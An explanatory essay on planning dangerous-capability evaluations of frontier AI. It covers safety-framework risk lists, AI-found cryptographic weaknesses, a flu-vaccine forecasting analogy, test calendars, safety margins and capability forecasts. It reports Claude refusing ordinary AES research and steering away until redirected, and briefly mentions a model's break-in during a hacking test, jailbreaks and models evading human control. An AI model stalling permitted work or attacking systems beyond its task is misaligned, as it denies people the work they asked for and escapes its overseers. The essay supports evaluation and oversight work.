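The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. It also takes what the company calls an exploratory approach to models that might use reasoning to evade human control.

| Risk | EU Code | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
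|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Yes | No | Research category | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control or misalignment | Yes | Yes | Research categories | Exploratory |
| Automated AI research | Not among the four | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | Yes | No | No | Yes |

All four lists include chemical and biological weapons, and all cover models escaping human control to some extent. The most surprising gap is that Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, given how well its models do on hacking tests. Anthropic describes the policy as focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, but it still tests cyber capabilities intensively. A developer may therefore test a capability that its policy doesn't list, but the policy ties no safeguards to a particular result.

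Some of the other gaps are also narrower than they appear in the table. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its regulatory obligations, covers the same four areas as the EU Code, including manipulation. The Code mentions the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of risk, though not as one of the four specified risks.

Two developers can also use the same heading and need different tests. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement if its effect, compared with how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, equals that of giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Anthropic asks whether its models could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or whether AI has helped double the pace of progress. A test of day-to-day engineering would suit OpenAI's threshold but leave Anthropic's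 questions largely unanswered. The two developers also use different baselines for biology. OpenAI compares a novice using the model with one using the tools of 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline. The control group in the laboratory trial described earlier had the internet of 2025, which matches neither baseline exactly.

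### When the list changes faster than the tests

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. The 2025 version stopped tracking persuasion and split autonomy into several parts. Anthropic has revised its thresholds more often. It changed its definition of automated research in April 2026 and again in July, and rewrote its threshold for novel weapons in May. It says the definition of automated research has "proven difficult to operationalize". A team that began a year-long test in early 2026 could have ended up accurately measuring a threshold that was no longer in use.

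Anthropic has largely stopped naming its tests in advance. In October 2024 it replaced a fixed set of evaluations with a requirement to argue, using the best evidence available at the time, that a model is far enough from each threshold. It said predefined tests might miss emerging risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve beforehand. This is sensible for a policy document, but someone still has to choose the slow tests early enough to start them on time.

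Broad headings stay relevant longer than narrow ones. OpenAI points out that it published its first framework well before models approached the capabilities it now sees, and Astra met the Critical cyber threshold almost three years after the company first listed cybersecurity. That is a success for listing capabilities in advance, but an easy one, because "cybersecurity" covers everything from fake emails to attacks on power stations and so was unlikely to be wrong. Such a broad heading also gave a team little help in deciding which tests to build.

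OpenAI tracks a capability only if the route to harm is plausible, the harm is severe, earlier tools could not have achieved the outcome, the damage is immediate or impossible to remedy, and evaluators can measure the capability. The last condition is a weakness because it keeps dangers without a good test off the main list, where they would have had the highest priority for staff and money. OpenAI's research categories are meant to address this, but they only help with dangers that someone has already noticed.

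### Cryptanalysis, which the lists did not name

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. But both are moving their own systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

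None of the four lists names cryptanalysis, the study of how to break ciphers and digital signatures. OpenAI's definition of cybersecurity is broad enough to include it, and the EU Code's category of cyber offence probably is too. But OpenAI's thresholds concern automated attacks and previously unknown software flaws, and evaluators designed tests such as ExploitBench to match. Those tests cover programming mistakes. A cipher can be mathematically weak even if every program that uses it is free of errors, so a model could do badly on exploit tests and still be dangerous to anyone who relies on that cipher. Barnett and Thiergart warn about unanticipated alternative routes like this one.

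Cryptanalysis seems to meet all five of OpenAI's conditions for tracking a capability. A serious break in a common cipher could expose financial and government systems. Nobody could have obtained such a break from a model in 2021. The damage could be irreversible, because an attacker who has recorded encrypted messages can read them even after everyone changes ciphers. By the summer of 2026, researchers could also measure models' ability at cryptanalysis.

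The ability was public knowledge by then. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) describes an attack by Claude Mythos Preview on HAWK, a candidate signature scheme for a US post-quantum standard. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Mythos found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. Experts had estimated that recovering a key for the smallest version would take 2^64 operations, and the attack reduced that to 2^38, about 67 million times fewer. Larger keys remained impractical to attack, and nobody was using HAWK in real products.

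Anyone listing dangerous capabilities in August 2026 therefore had good reason to include cryptanalysis. A year earlier, including it would have meant predicting a future capability, because according to Anthropic, models could not yet break even the most basic ciphers. In July, Anthropic also asked how researchers should respond if a model found a weakness with immediate real-world consequences. Neither its own policy nor OpenAI's had answered that question for cryptography.

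Despite the omission, both companies say they test cryptographic abilities before release, and Anthropic had already helped academics build CryptanalysisBench, a collection of ciphers for models to attack. But the frameworks lacked a threshold agreed in advance, with safeguards attached. The companies are now adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They are withholding their methods and exact dates, so outsiders can't tell how long the models had the ability before anyone noticed, or whether an earlier test would have helped.

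### Testing without a list

Evaluators can also look for abilities without deciding beforehand exactly what would count as success. In this open-ended testing, they give a model a broad goal or explore what it can do, then follow up on anything striking. OpenAI's first framework included a process for identifying "unknown unknowns", and Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page describes a permanent team that tries to find the full extent of its models' abilities.

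In Anthropic's cryptography work, one researcher built a system in which Claude could propose and test ideas, then asked it to improve on the best attack against AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, but cryptographers often study versions with fewer. Claude found an attack on a seven-round version that is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. The attack would still need 2^105 chosen messages, so it is no threat in practice. Other searches produced an attack on LEA, a cipher for small devices. It covers 13 of the cipher's 24 rounds and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer.

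Evaluators sometimes discover one ability while testing for another. Astra found two unreported software flaws during a test about known ones, and the Hugging Face break-in began during a hacking test. A score that counted only completed tasks would not have shown either result, so evaluators need to read records of what models do as well as their scores.

Once a search finds an ability, evaluators can make it into a regular test. Anthropic plans to use CryptanalysisBench to track how models improve. Checking whether the model is right may be the hard part. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that anyone can check a complete attack by running the code to see whether it recovers the key. Subtle speed-ups are much harder to check. Computer-verified proofs can help, but an expert may still have to confirm that the theorem states what was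 intended. Claude took about a week to find the AES attack, and two researchers then spent nearly a month becoming confident that it worked.

A team is unlikely to discover a dangerous ability in a field where none of its members could recognise a good result. Anthropic's researchers, who were not cryptographers, say they are reaching the limits of their own knowledge and spend most of their time on verification.

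Open-ended testing can add capabilities to the list, but it can't show that the list is complete. Its failures are even harder to interpret than those of an ordinary test. At first Claude refused to work seriously on AES, insisting that no improvement was possible, and later it tried to switch to a different cipher. The researcher kept sending it back to AES. Someone with less patience would have concluded that the model couldn't find an improvement. The search was also only partly open-ended, because people had chosen both the field and the cipher.

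Software inspectors sometimes have two teams search for faults separately, then use the overlap in their findings to estimate how many faults both teams missed. The smaller the overlap, the more faults probably remain. Anthropic and OpenAI searched separately, but they have not said whether they found the same weaknesses. Even a large overlap would be weak evidence that they had found everything, since two companies with similar models and staff are likely to look in the same places. The comparison also gives no information about fields that neither company tried.

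## Deciding how early to choose

Once evaluators have a list of capabilities, they have to decide when to commit to building particular tests. If they commit early, they have time for pilots, human baselines and laboratory trials, but they have to guess at the abilities of a model that may not exist for another year. Waiting lets them learn more about what models can do, but may leave time only for quick tests. Vaccine planners face the same trade-off, and researchers have estimated how much influenza forecasts would improve if planners could wait.

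### How much waiting improves an influenza forecast

Huddleston and Bedford (2025), in *Timely vaccine strain selection and genomic surveillance improve evolutionary forecast accuracy*, used H3N2 hemagglutinin sequences from samples collected between April 2005 and October 2019. For successive dates in that period, they forecast which viruses would be circulating 12, 9, 6 and 3 months later. Twelve months is roughly the time from a selection meeting to the peak of the vaccine's target season. Their model uses each virus's family tree and mutations to estimate how well it is likely to spread. They sampled 90 sequences a month, spread as evenly as possible over ten regions, because Europe and North America submit far more than their share.

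Huddleston and Bedford also varied how quickly sequences became available. For samples from 2019, an average of 98 days passed between a patient's swab and the submission of the sequence to the shared database. They compared this realistic delay of about three months with a one-month delay, which laboratories had achieved for the COVID-19 virus, and with no delay.

They measured how many amino acids, on average, separated the predicted viruses from those that later circulated, giving common viruses more weight. They also measured the error in each clade's predicted share. For example, if the model predicted that a clade would make up 50% of viruses and it made up 30%, the error was 20 percentage points. The table gives the results with realistic reporting delays. Its clade errors are for large clades, which made up at least 10% of viruses when the forecast began.

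| Months ahead | Distance from the future population (amino acids) | Mean error for large clades (percentage points) | Median error for large clades (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6.78 | 20 | 12 |
| 9 | 6.04 | 19 | 12 |
| 6 | 5.03 | 15 | 12 |
| 3 | 3.85 | 10 | 7 |

Shortening the forecast horizon from 12 months to 6 reduced both the distance and the mean error by about a quarter. The paper's abstract says that errors fell "to 25% of the 12-month average", which would be a fall of three quarters, but its tables and discussion show a fall of about a quarter.

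The median error for large clades was the same at 12 months and at six, so a typical forecast was about as good 12 months ahead as six. The mean error was lower at six months because there were fewer very large errors. When Huddleston and Bedford added up the errors for all clades at each of 31 future dates, the six-month forecast was more accurate than the 12-month one at only 19.

They report an average improvement of 53% on this combined measure. This is a difference of 53 percentage points, because they subtracted one sum of errors from another. *Down to the wire*, a summary from their own institution, Fred Hutch, describes it as cutting errors by more than half, which the figure doesn't show.

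Faster reporting alone did not improve the 12-month forecast. Cutting the average delay from three months to one left the distance almost unchanged, at 6.77 amino acids, and the combined error grew by 11 percentage points on average. This is odd, because the newer data showed much more accurately which clades were common when the forecast began.

Huddleston and Bedford suspect that their forecasting model is responsible. It tends to overestimate how much large clades will grow, and more recent sequences from those clades may make this worse. To test this, they replaced the model's estimates of how well each virus would spread with values calculated afterwards from what had happened. Faster reporting then did improve the forecasts, by 0.27 amino acids on average, compared with 1.1 for halving the forecast horizon. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it.

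Faster reporting helped more at short range. Three months ahead, it reduced the distance from 3.85 to 3.32 amino acids. It may also help laboratories choose which candidate viruses to prepare, but the study did not measure this.

These percentages measure genetic change, and a vaccine several mutations away from the circulating virus can still protect people, as it did in 2025–26. They also can't be applied to AI, because no steady rate of change, like the virus's three or four mutations a year, limits how far capabilities can move. But the study does suggest the hypothesis that evaluators may gain more from learning to build tests faster than from getting quicker news about current models.

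### The extra month in 2019

In February 2019, WHO's experts put off choosing the H3N2 strain for the flu vaccine for a month, though they chose the other strains on schedule. *WHO recommendations for influenza virus vaccine composition* (2019), from ECDC, the European Union's disease-control agency, attributes the delay to the diversity of recent H3N2 viruses. According to CIDRAP's *WHO changes H1N1 flu vaccine strain, punts on H3N2*, most H3N2 samples since the previous September belonged to a subclade called 3C.2a1b, but another clade, 3C.3a, had risen sharply in several regions since November. WHO's *Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines* (2019) records the experts' choice on 21 March of A/Kansas/14/2017, a 3C.3a virus.

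Even a four-week delay put pressure on production. IFPMA, the drug industry's international federation, described the delay as unexpected but not unprecedented in its *Statement on influenza vaccine supply in the 2019-20 Northern Hemisphere season* (2019). Becker's Hospital Review reported in *WHO unveils final recommendations for 2019-20 flu vaccine* that the late decision, combined with the large changes to the vaccine, could delay manufacturing.

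The vaccine still matched poorly. Gouma, Weirick and Hensley (2020) explain in *Antigenic assessment of the H3N2 component* that the 3C.3a clade had unexpectedly dominated the later part of the 2018–19 season in the United States, while competing clades remained common in most other places. The next winter, very little H3N2 circulated in the United States, and 58% of the H3N2 viruses sequenced in Europe belonged to 3C.2a, one of the competing clades.

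Gouma and colleagues also tested blood from 62 adults who had received the vaccine. Of these, 97% had detectable antibodies against the egg-grown vaccine virus, but only 56% had them against 3C.2a1b. The average antibody titre was 209 against the egg-grown virus, 78 against the natural version of the same strain and 25 against 3C.2a1b. Growing the virus in eggs had therefore weakened the match even with the clade the experts had chosen. Protection may have been better than these results suggest, because interim Canadian estimates of effectiveness against H3N2 were relatively high, although most Canadian H3N2 viruses were not 3C.3a.

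Nobody knows whether choosing in February would have turned out better, since the experts might have picked the same clade. The extra month gave them more data on how fast 3C.3a was rising, but they needed to know whether it would still be rising the following winter. Based on Huddleston and Bedford's averages, forecasting 11 months ahead instead of 12 reduces the error by only about a quarter of an amino acid.

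Evaluators can learn more from how the experts postponed the decision than from the result. The experts delayed only the component they were unsure about, so manufacturers could start on the others. An evaluation team can likewise commit to some tests now and wait to decide on others until it knows more.

### Vaccines that are faster to make

Planners could choose strains much later if manufacturers needed less time to make the vaccine. An mRNA vaccine gives the recipient's cells genetic instructions for making hemagglutinin, so manufacturers don't have to grow the virus in eggs. Huddleston and Bedford think this technology could cut the time between choosing strains and the peak of the flu season from 12 months to 6.

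In a letter dated 5 August, FDA (2026) approved mFlusiva, Moderna's mRNA influenza vaccine, for people aged 50 and over. The approval for those aged 65 and over is accelerated, so Moderna still has to confirm the benefit. Gounder (2026), in *This season's flu shot is a partial match again*, describes mFlusiva as the first mRNA influenza vaccine licensed in the United States. In a trial with about 40,800 participants, 2.0% of those who received mFlusiva caught influenza, compared with 2.8% of those who received a standard vaccine. The trial did not compare selection dates, so it is not evidence for choosing later.

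The approval also hasn't changed when the strains are chosen. FDA accepted a protocol for updating them each year, so Moderna doesn't need to submit a new licence application, but the agency must still approve each update before the company can sell the vaccine. The letter does not mention choosing strains later than usual. Manufacturers of egg-based vaccines still need a decision in February, regardless of what Moderna can do.

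Kissler, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Potential Reduction in Morbidity and Mortality*, estimated what delaying the choice of vaccine strain by three months would have achieved between 2011 and 2019. In 2012, 2014 and 2017, waiting would have revealed an H3N2 strain with a predicted titre more than four times lower than the vaccine strain's. In 2012 the vaccine worked well despite the imperfect match, and little influenza circulated in the season covered by the 2017 choice. Their mathematical model predicted a substantial benefit only for 2014, a fall of 15% to 20% in hospital admissions and deaths.

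Six of the seven authors worked for Moderna and the seventh advised it, so they had an interest in showing that later selection is valuable. Yet they found a large benefit only once in nine years, which does little to serve that interest. The 15% to 20% figure deserves more caution because it comes from a model described only in outline in a short conference abstract.

A three-month delay would not have been enough for the 2025–26 vaccine either, because CDC identified subclade K about four months after the choice. A six-month delay would have moved the decision to the end of August, when K was already spreading quickly. A modest delay may therefore help a great deal in some years and not at all in others, depending on when the new variant appears.

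### A calendar for evaluators

AI evaluators can choose different tests at different times. They can set a start date for each test by counting back from the decision it is for, allowing time to build the test, run it, analyse the results and act on them.

Acting on a result can take weeks, as it did when OpenAI hardened its systems after the Hugging Face break-in. Safeguards against misuse may take longer still, because the developer has to check that they work. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template written as if by an imaginary developer. Before releasing a model that could help non-experts make biological weapons, this developer must verify that thousands of hours of attempts can't produce a "universal jailbreak" that defeats its safeguards. Ten people working full time would need five weeks to put in 2,000 hours, and the developer would then have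 to fix any problems they found.

Running a test usually takes less time. The 20 business days in the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) cover designing or adapting the test as well as running and analysing it. That is enough time to adapt an existing test, but not to organise a laboratory trial like the one with novices.

Build times vary the most. OpenAI's set of recent software flaws took weeks to build, while the laboratory trial took more than a year from start to finish. A human baseline of 3,000 hours would take ten full-time specialists seven and a half weeks, and they couldn't start until the tasks were ready.

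Suppose a developer plans to release a model four weeks after training ends. It also wants to let the model work as an agent on the company's own systems, starting 12 weeks before training ends. It needs to act on the results of its hacking tests before granting that access, and on the results of its biology trial before release. The durations in the table are assumptions, roughly in line with the cases above.

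| | Set of recent software flaws | Simulated company network | Laboratory trial with novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision that needs the result | Internal use as an agent | Internal use as an agent | Release |
| Time to act on the result | 4 weeks | 4 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Time to run and analyse | 1 week | 2 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Time to build | 4 weeks | 26 weeks | 44 weeks |
| Latest date to start building | 21 weeks before training ends | 44 weeks before | 60 weeks before |
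| Latest date to have a model to test | 17 weeks before training ends | 18 weeks before | 16 weeks before |

The start dates are nine months apart. The team can put off the set of software flaws until about five months before training ends and learn from every model that comes out in the meantime. It has to commit to the laboratory trial well over a year before release, which is further ahead than the 12 months the Code of Practice asks developers to consider when they review their safety frameworks.

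Evaluators can build the test before the new model exists, but they need some version of the model to run it. In this example, the trial has to begin 16 weeks before training ends, so participants would use a checkpoint that is probably weaker than the released model. Twelve weeks is also optimistic for running and analysing the trial, given how long the real trial's results took to appear.

The developer could avoid this problem by postponing the release. Vaccine planners can't postpone winter, so in this respect choosing late is less risky for AI evaluators than for them. A delay costs money, though, and a competitor may release a similar model anyway. Postponing the release also wouldn't prevent harm that the model causes during training, unless the developer stopped training too. Because the developer controls the schedule, training may finish sooner than the evaluators expected. If it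 ended eight weeks early and the developer still released the model four weeks after training, the eight weeks set aside for acting on the trial's results would be lost.

Developers can also add safeguards before the result is in. METR notes that the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think all did this for biological risks. They treated their models as if they might have reached the relevant threshold, though they hadn't shown that they had. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar approach, in which a developer uses safeguards strong enough for any plausible result and continues testing during a limited release. If the model turns out to be harmless, the safeguards may block legitimate questions from researchers unnecessarily. But when a test takes a year, adding safeguards early is probably better than hoping the test finishes on time, provided the safeguards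 are ready.

Evaluators could also try to shorten the building stage, as mRNA technology does for vaccines. For a laboratory trial, they could reserve the space, recruit participants and decide the scoring rules before choosing the exact procedure to test. For a simulated network, they could build offices, servers and alarms as standard parts and combine them later. Similarly, the protocol that FDA accepted for mFlusiva specifies how Moderna will change the strain, but not which strain it will use. Evaluators would then have to choose only a broad category of test a year ahead, such as "hacking" or "laboratory work", which is less likely than a specific task to go out of date.

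### When to test during training

Evaluators can plan when a test should be ready, but a dangerous ability may appear at any stage of training. Developers therefore set trigger points, which are moments when they will run tests whether or not anyone is worried. Measure 1.1 of the Code of Practice requires each developer that signs the Code to describe and justify its trigger points in its safety framework, along with estimates of when its models will reach higher levels of risk. Under Measure 1.2, developers can define trigger points by date, training compute, stage of development, who has access to the model, how much compute it uses when it runs, or what tools it has.

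The tests at these points can be light, such as automated benchmarks, and don't have to meet the Code's full standards for evaluations. Depending on the results, the developer may have to investigate further or begin a full risk assessment. Whatever the results, it must carry out a full assessment before putting the model on the market. The Code does not say how many trigger points are enough, so a developer could describe its trigger points clearly but choose very few. Whether developers choose enough will depend largely on whether the EU's AI Office, which receives the frameworks, challenges weak justifications.

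The imaginary developer in METR's template tests its model each time effective compute doubles and after each phase of later training. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in training methods. The developer also tests the model before giving it new tools, letting more teams use it, or relying on it for important internal work.

If a developer tests a model each time its training compute doubles, the tests can be far apart in time. In a 120-day training run that uses computing power at a steady rate, the last few doublings are complete on days 15, 30, 60 and 120. After the test on day 60, the developer would not test the model again until the end of the run, when the model is most capable. Testing every two weeks as well would close that gap.

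Trigger points based on tools and access cover a different danger, which is that a model can do more damage once it has an internet connection, even if its abilities stay the same. A demanding evaluation, like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in, can be the first time a model has both the tools and a reason to attack something. Developers therefore need to do a quick check of the model's hacking ability and the test environment's security before they start such an evaluation.

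### How much safety margin to leave

A checkpoint that falls just short of a threshold may pass it before the finished model is released. Developers allow for this with a safety margin, acting before a result reaches the level they consider dangerous. Measure 4.1 of the Code of Practice requires a margin for every risk a developer identifies. It must account for improvements after the test, the possibility that evaluators missed some of what the model can do, the accuracy of similar assessments in the past, and the chance that safeguards will fail. Measure 4.2 also requires a developer to act if it can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable, even if the risk is acceptable now.

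Neither the Code nor METR's template specifies how large the margin should be, and Anthropic's October 2024 policy also left it to judgement. A developer can calculate part of the margin by assuming a rate of progress. In METR's template, a model reaches the cyber threshold when it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. If the length of challenge that models can manage doubles every four months, a developer that needs four months to run its tests and prepare safeguards would have to begin when a model can handle four-hour challenges. A developer that needs eight months would have to begin at two-hour challenges.

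The template also requires the imaginary developer to have strong protection against theft before it develops a model that reaches this threshold. Testing the finished model would be too late for that, so the developer has to act on test results from a weaker model or an early checkpoint. The longer its security work takes, the earlier it has to start.

Allowing for poor elicitation is harder. In Barnett and Thiergart's example, better tools raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by more than a margin based on a few months of normal progress would have covered. No sensible margin can make up for a badly run test, so evaluators should put serious effort into elicitation before relying on a margin.

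The Frontier Model Forum suggests either leaving a margin for better techniques or treating a result as valid only for a limited time. Both options require a guess about how fast techniques will improve, but retesting when a result expires lets evaluators correct that guess. If people can freely download the model, however, a retest may reveal a danger that the developer can no longer contain. The developer therefore needs a wider margin before releasing a model this way than before releasing one it can withdraw.

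## Forecasting test scores from trends

To plan backward from a decision, evaluators need to estimate when a model will reach the ability they are worried about. The easiest way is to plot past results and extend the trend. One such forecast, made in early 2025, did well on a familiar benchmark about a year ahead. In 2026, however, several of the trends changed slope, though not all together.

### From training compute to loss

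During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average penalty for giving the correct token a low probability. The penalty is usually the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so a model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 60% would have a loss of 0.51.

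Loss is attractive to forecasters because it falls smoothly as developers train larger models on more text. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, trace the main results. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and his colleagues found that loss follows a regular curve over many orders of magnitude of computing power. Hoffmann and colleagues improved the curve in 2022:

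L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of adjustable values in the network, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and E is the loss that would remain however large both became. Researchers estimate the other constants in this relationship, called a scaling law, from real training runs. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. A developer can therefore fit the constants on small runs, work out how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between a bigger network and more text, and predict the loss of a large run before starting it.

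A team can infer very little about what a model will be able to do from its predicted loss. Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies should use loss as a shared measure of progress. He expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. But in a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he adds that he doesn't know what they will be and that "we may not be testing for them today". An evaluation team could treat this warning as a reason to hurry, but it would still have to decide which test to build.

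Loss is also hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per token without making the model better. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect the effects of later reinforcement learning, which may account for much of a model's skill at hacking or programming.

### A single score for general ability

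Forecasters can predict test results more closely by using existing test results. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and Pimpale and colleagues cite work by Ruan and colleagues in which a single number per model accounted for about 80% of the variation in benchmark scores. Pimpale and colleagues call this number PC-1. It is the weighted combination of scores that varies most across models, and it is found by principal component analysis.

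They also use Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose which of two models' answers they prefer. As in chess, beating a strong opponent raises a rating more than beating a weak one. PC-1 stops being useful once the best models have nearly perfect scores on all its benchmarks. Elo has no such ceiling, but it only measures a model relative to the others in the pool.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks on one open-ended scale. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6 in March 2026. Neighbouring models are often hard to tell apart because their uncertainty intervals overlap. The interval for GPT-5.2 Pro runs from 153.0 to 157.2, and the one for GPT-5.3 Codex, released two months later, runs from 153.7 to 159.7. Forecasters therefore have to rely on the trend across many models, and that trend has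 already changed once. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the best score had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before.

### From a release date to a test score

Pimpale and colleagues wanted to predict scores on particular benchmarks for the best model available at a given time. Their preferred method has two steps. They first fit a straight line to the general scores of models that were the best of their day, and extend it to a future date. They then convert the general score into a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve:

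general score = c × release date + d

benchmark score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a × general score + b))

The curve is S-shaped because a benchmark score can't go below 0% or above 100%. Equal steps in general ability might take a model from 12% to 27%, then to 50%, 73% and 88%. A model near the bottom can therefore improve a lot with little change in its score, which can then climb quickly as the model improves further.

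They compared this method with five others. Each of the six predicts the benchmark score from either release date or training compute, either directly or by first estimating Elo or PC-1. For the backtest, they sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. On each of six benchmarks, they fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error, in percentage points, for models that were the best when released. It is measured as root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight.

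| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

A model's release date predicts its ability better than compute does. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that this is because the date reflects both larger training runs and better training methods, whereas compute reflects only the size of the run. Some of the backtest's test periods lasted only two months, which is a serious weakness for anyone planning a year ahead.

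The actual forecasts used release date to predict a model's Elo rating, and Elo to predict its benchmark score, because companies had mostly stopped publishing their training compute and nearly every leading model had an Elo rating. Separate forecasts covered a simple agent set-up and the best public one. Elicitation greatly affected scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, with the simple set-up and 62% with the best one. The forecasts also covered Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research and on which a score of 1 matches human experts.

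| Benchmark | January 2026, simple set-up | January 2026, best set-up | Forecast date for a high score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast | 1 in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The dates assume the best set-up, except for RE-Bench.

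The main SWE-bench forecast was good. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% when Anthropic released it in February 2026, so the forecast of 87% was about six points too high, which is less than the method's typical error in the backtest. Claude Mythos Preview then scored 93.9% in early April, about a month after the forecast date for 90%. Some of this accuracy was luck, because the forecast was too high in February and too low in April. Scores rose 13 points in two months, much faster than the curve implied. The 54% forecast is harder to check because it applies only to the researchers' own simple set-up.

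A forecast can predict a test score correctly and still be a poor guide to a model's ability. METR's *Notes* includes a March 2026 finding that software project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. Someone who took a correctly forecast score of 80% to mean that a model could do four-fifths of this work would have greatly overestimated its ability.

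The method also requires past scores, which don't exist for a test that hasn't been built. Evaluators can get them later by running older models on the new test, but by then they have already done the months of work that the forecast was supposed to guide. Before building the test, they have to forecast scores on an existing one instead. For example, a team considering a simulated company network could forecast scores on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and hope that models get better at moving through networks as they get better at the puzzles.

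### Measuring tasks by how long they take people

METR's time horizon avoids part of this problem by putting many different tasks on one scale. A model's 50% horizon is the length of task it is predicted to complete half the time, where length means how long the task takes a human expert. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff pay skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and record how long the successful attempts take. They run each model six times on every task, fit a curve that gives the chance of success for each task length, and find the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

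The horizon measures task difficulty, and the model usually finishes much faster than a person would. The horizon also doesn't show how much a model's results vary among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

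Hours are a convenient unit because planners can estimate how long a dangerous task would take a person before they build a test of it. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. But a model with a 20-hour horizon won't necessarily complete it half the time, because METR measures horizons on self-contained tasks that have clear goals and can be scored automatically, and it found that models do worse on messier work. METR has also seen horizons grow similarly in other fields, though their absolute lengths are quite different.

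When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, it found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recently, the doubling time has been closer to four months. A forecaster can project the horizon by multiplying its current value by 2^(months ahead ÷ doubling time in months). The table starts from 12 hours, roughly the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6.

| Months ahead | If the horizon doubles every four months | If it doubles every two months |
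|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 hours | 34 hours |
| 6 | 34 hours | 96 hours |
| 12 | 96 hours | 768 hours |

The two forecasts differ by a factor of less than three after six months and by a factor of eight after a year. This gap affects what a team should do now. Suppose the team is worried about an attack that would take a specialist 40 hours, and the simulated network needed to test for it takes six months to build. At the slower rate, models would reach that level in about seven months, so the test would be ready in time. At the faster rate, they would reach it in three and a half months, before the test was ready.

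Forecasts of very long horizons, such as 768 hours, also depend partly on guesses about what tasks of that length would be. METR (2026) warned in January that different reasonable ways of extending its task collection to months or years of work could produce quite different trends. METR's tasks can all be done alone, but most jobs that take a person months involve other people.

### When a test reaches its ceiling

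METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. The top of that interval is about six and a half times the bottom. If horizons double every four months, that gap equals nearly 11 months of progress, so any forecast starts with that much uncertainty. Since May, METR has warned on its website that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks.

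The trouble was a shortage of long tasks. In January, METR (2026) had enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that would take people eight hours or more had risen from 14 to 31. That is still so few that each one has a large effect on the result. *How to game the METR plot* made this criticism of the earlier collection, in which one or two extra successes on the most influential tasks could considerably lengthen a model's horizon. It also objected that many of those tasks were hacking puzzles and machine-learning exercises, which developers train their models to do. This second objection matters less to people worried about hacking, because training hard on hacking tasks probably will increase hacking ability, and evaluators want to know about that increase. But it does mean that the horizon is a poor guide to fields that developers train on less.

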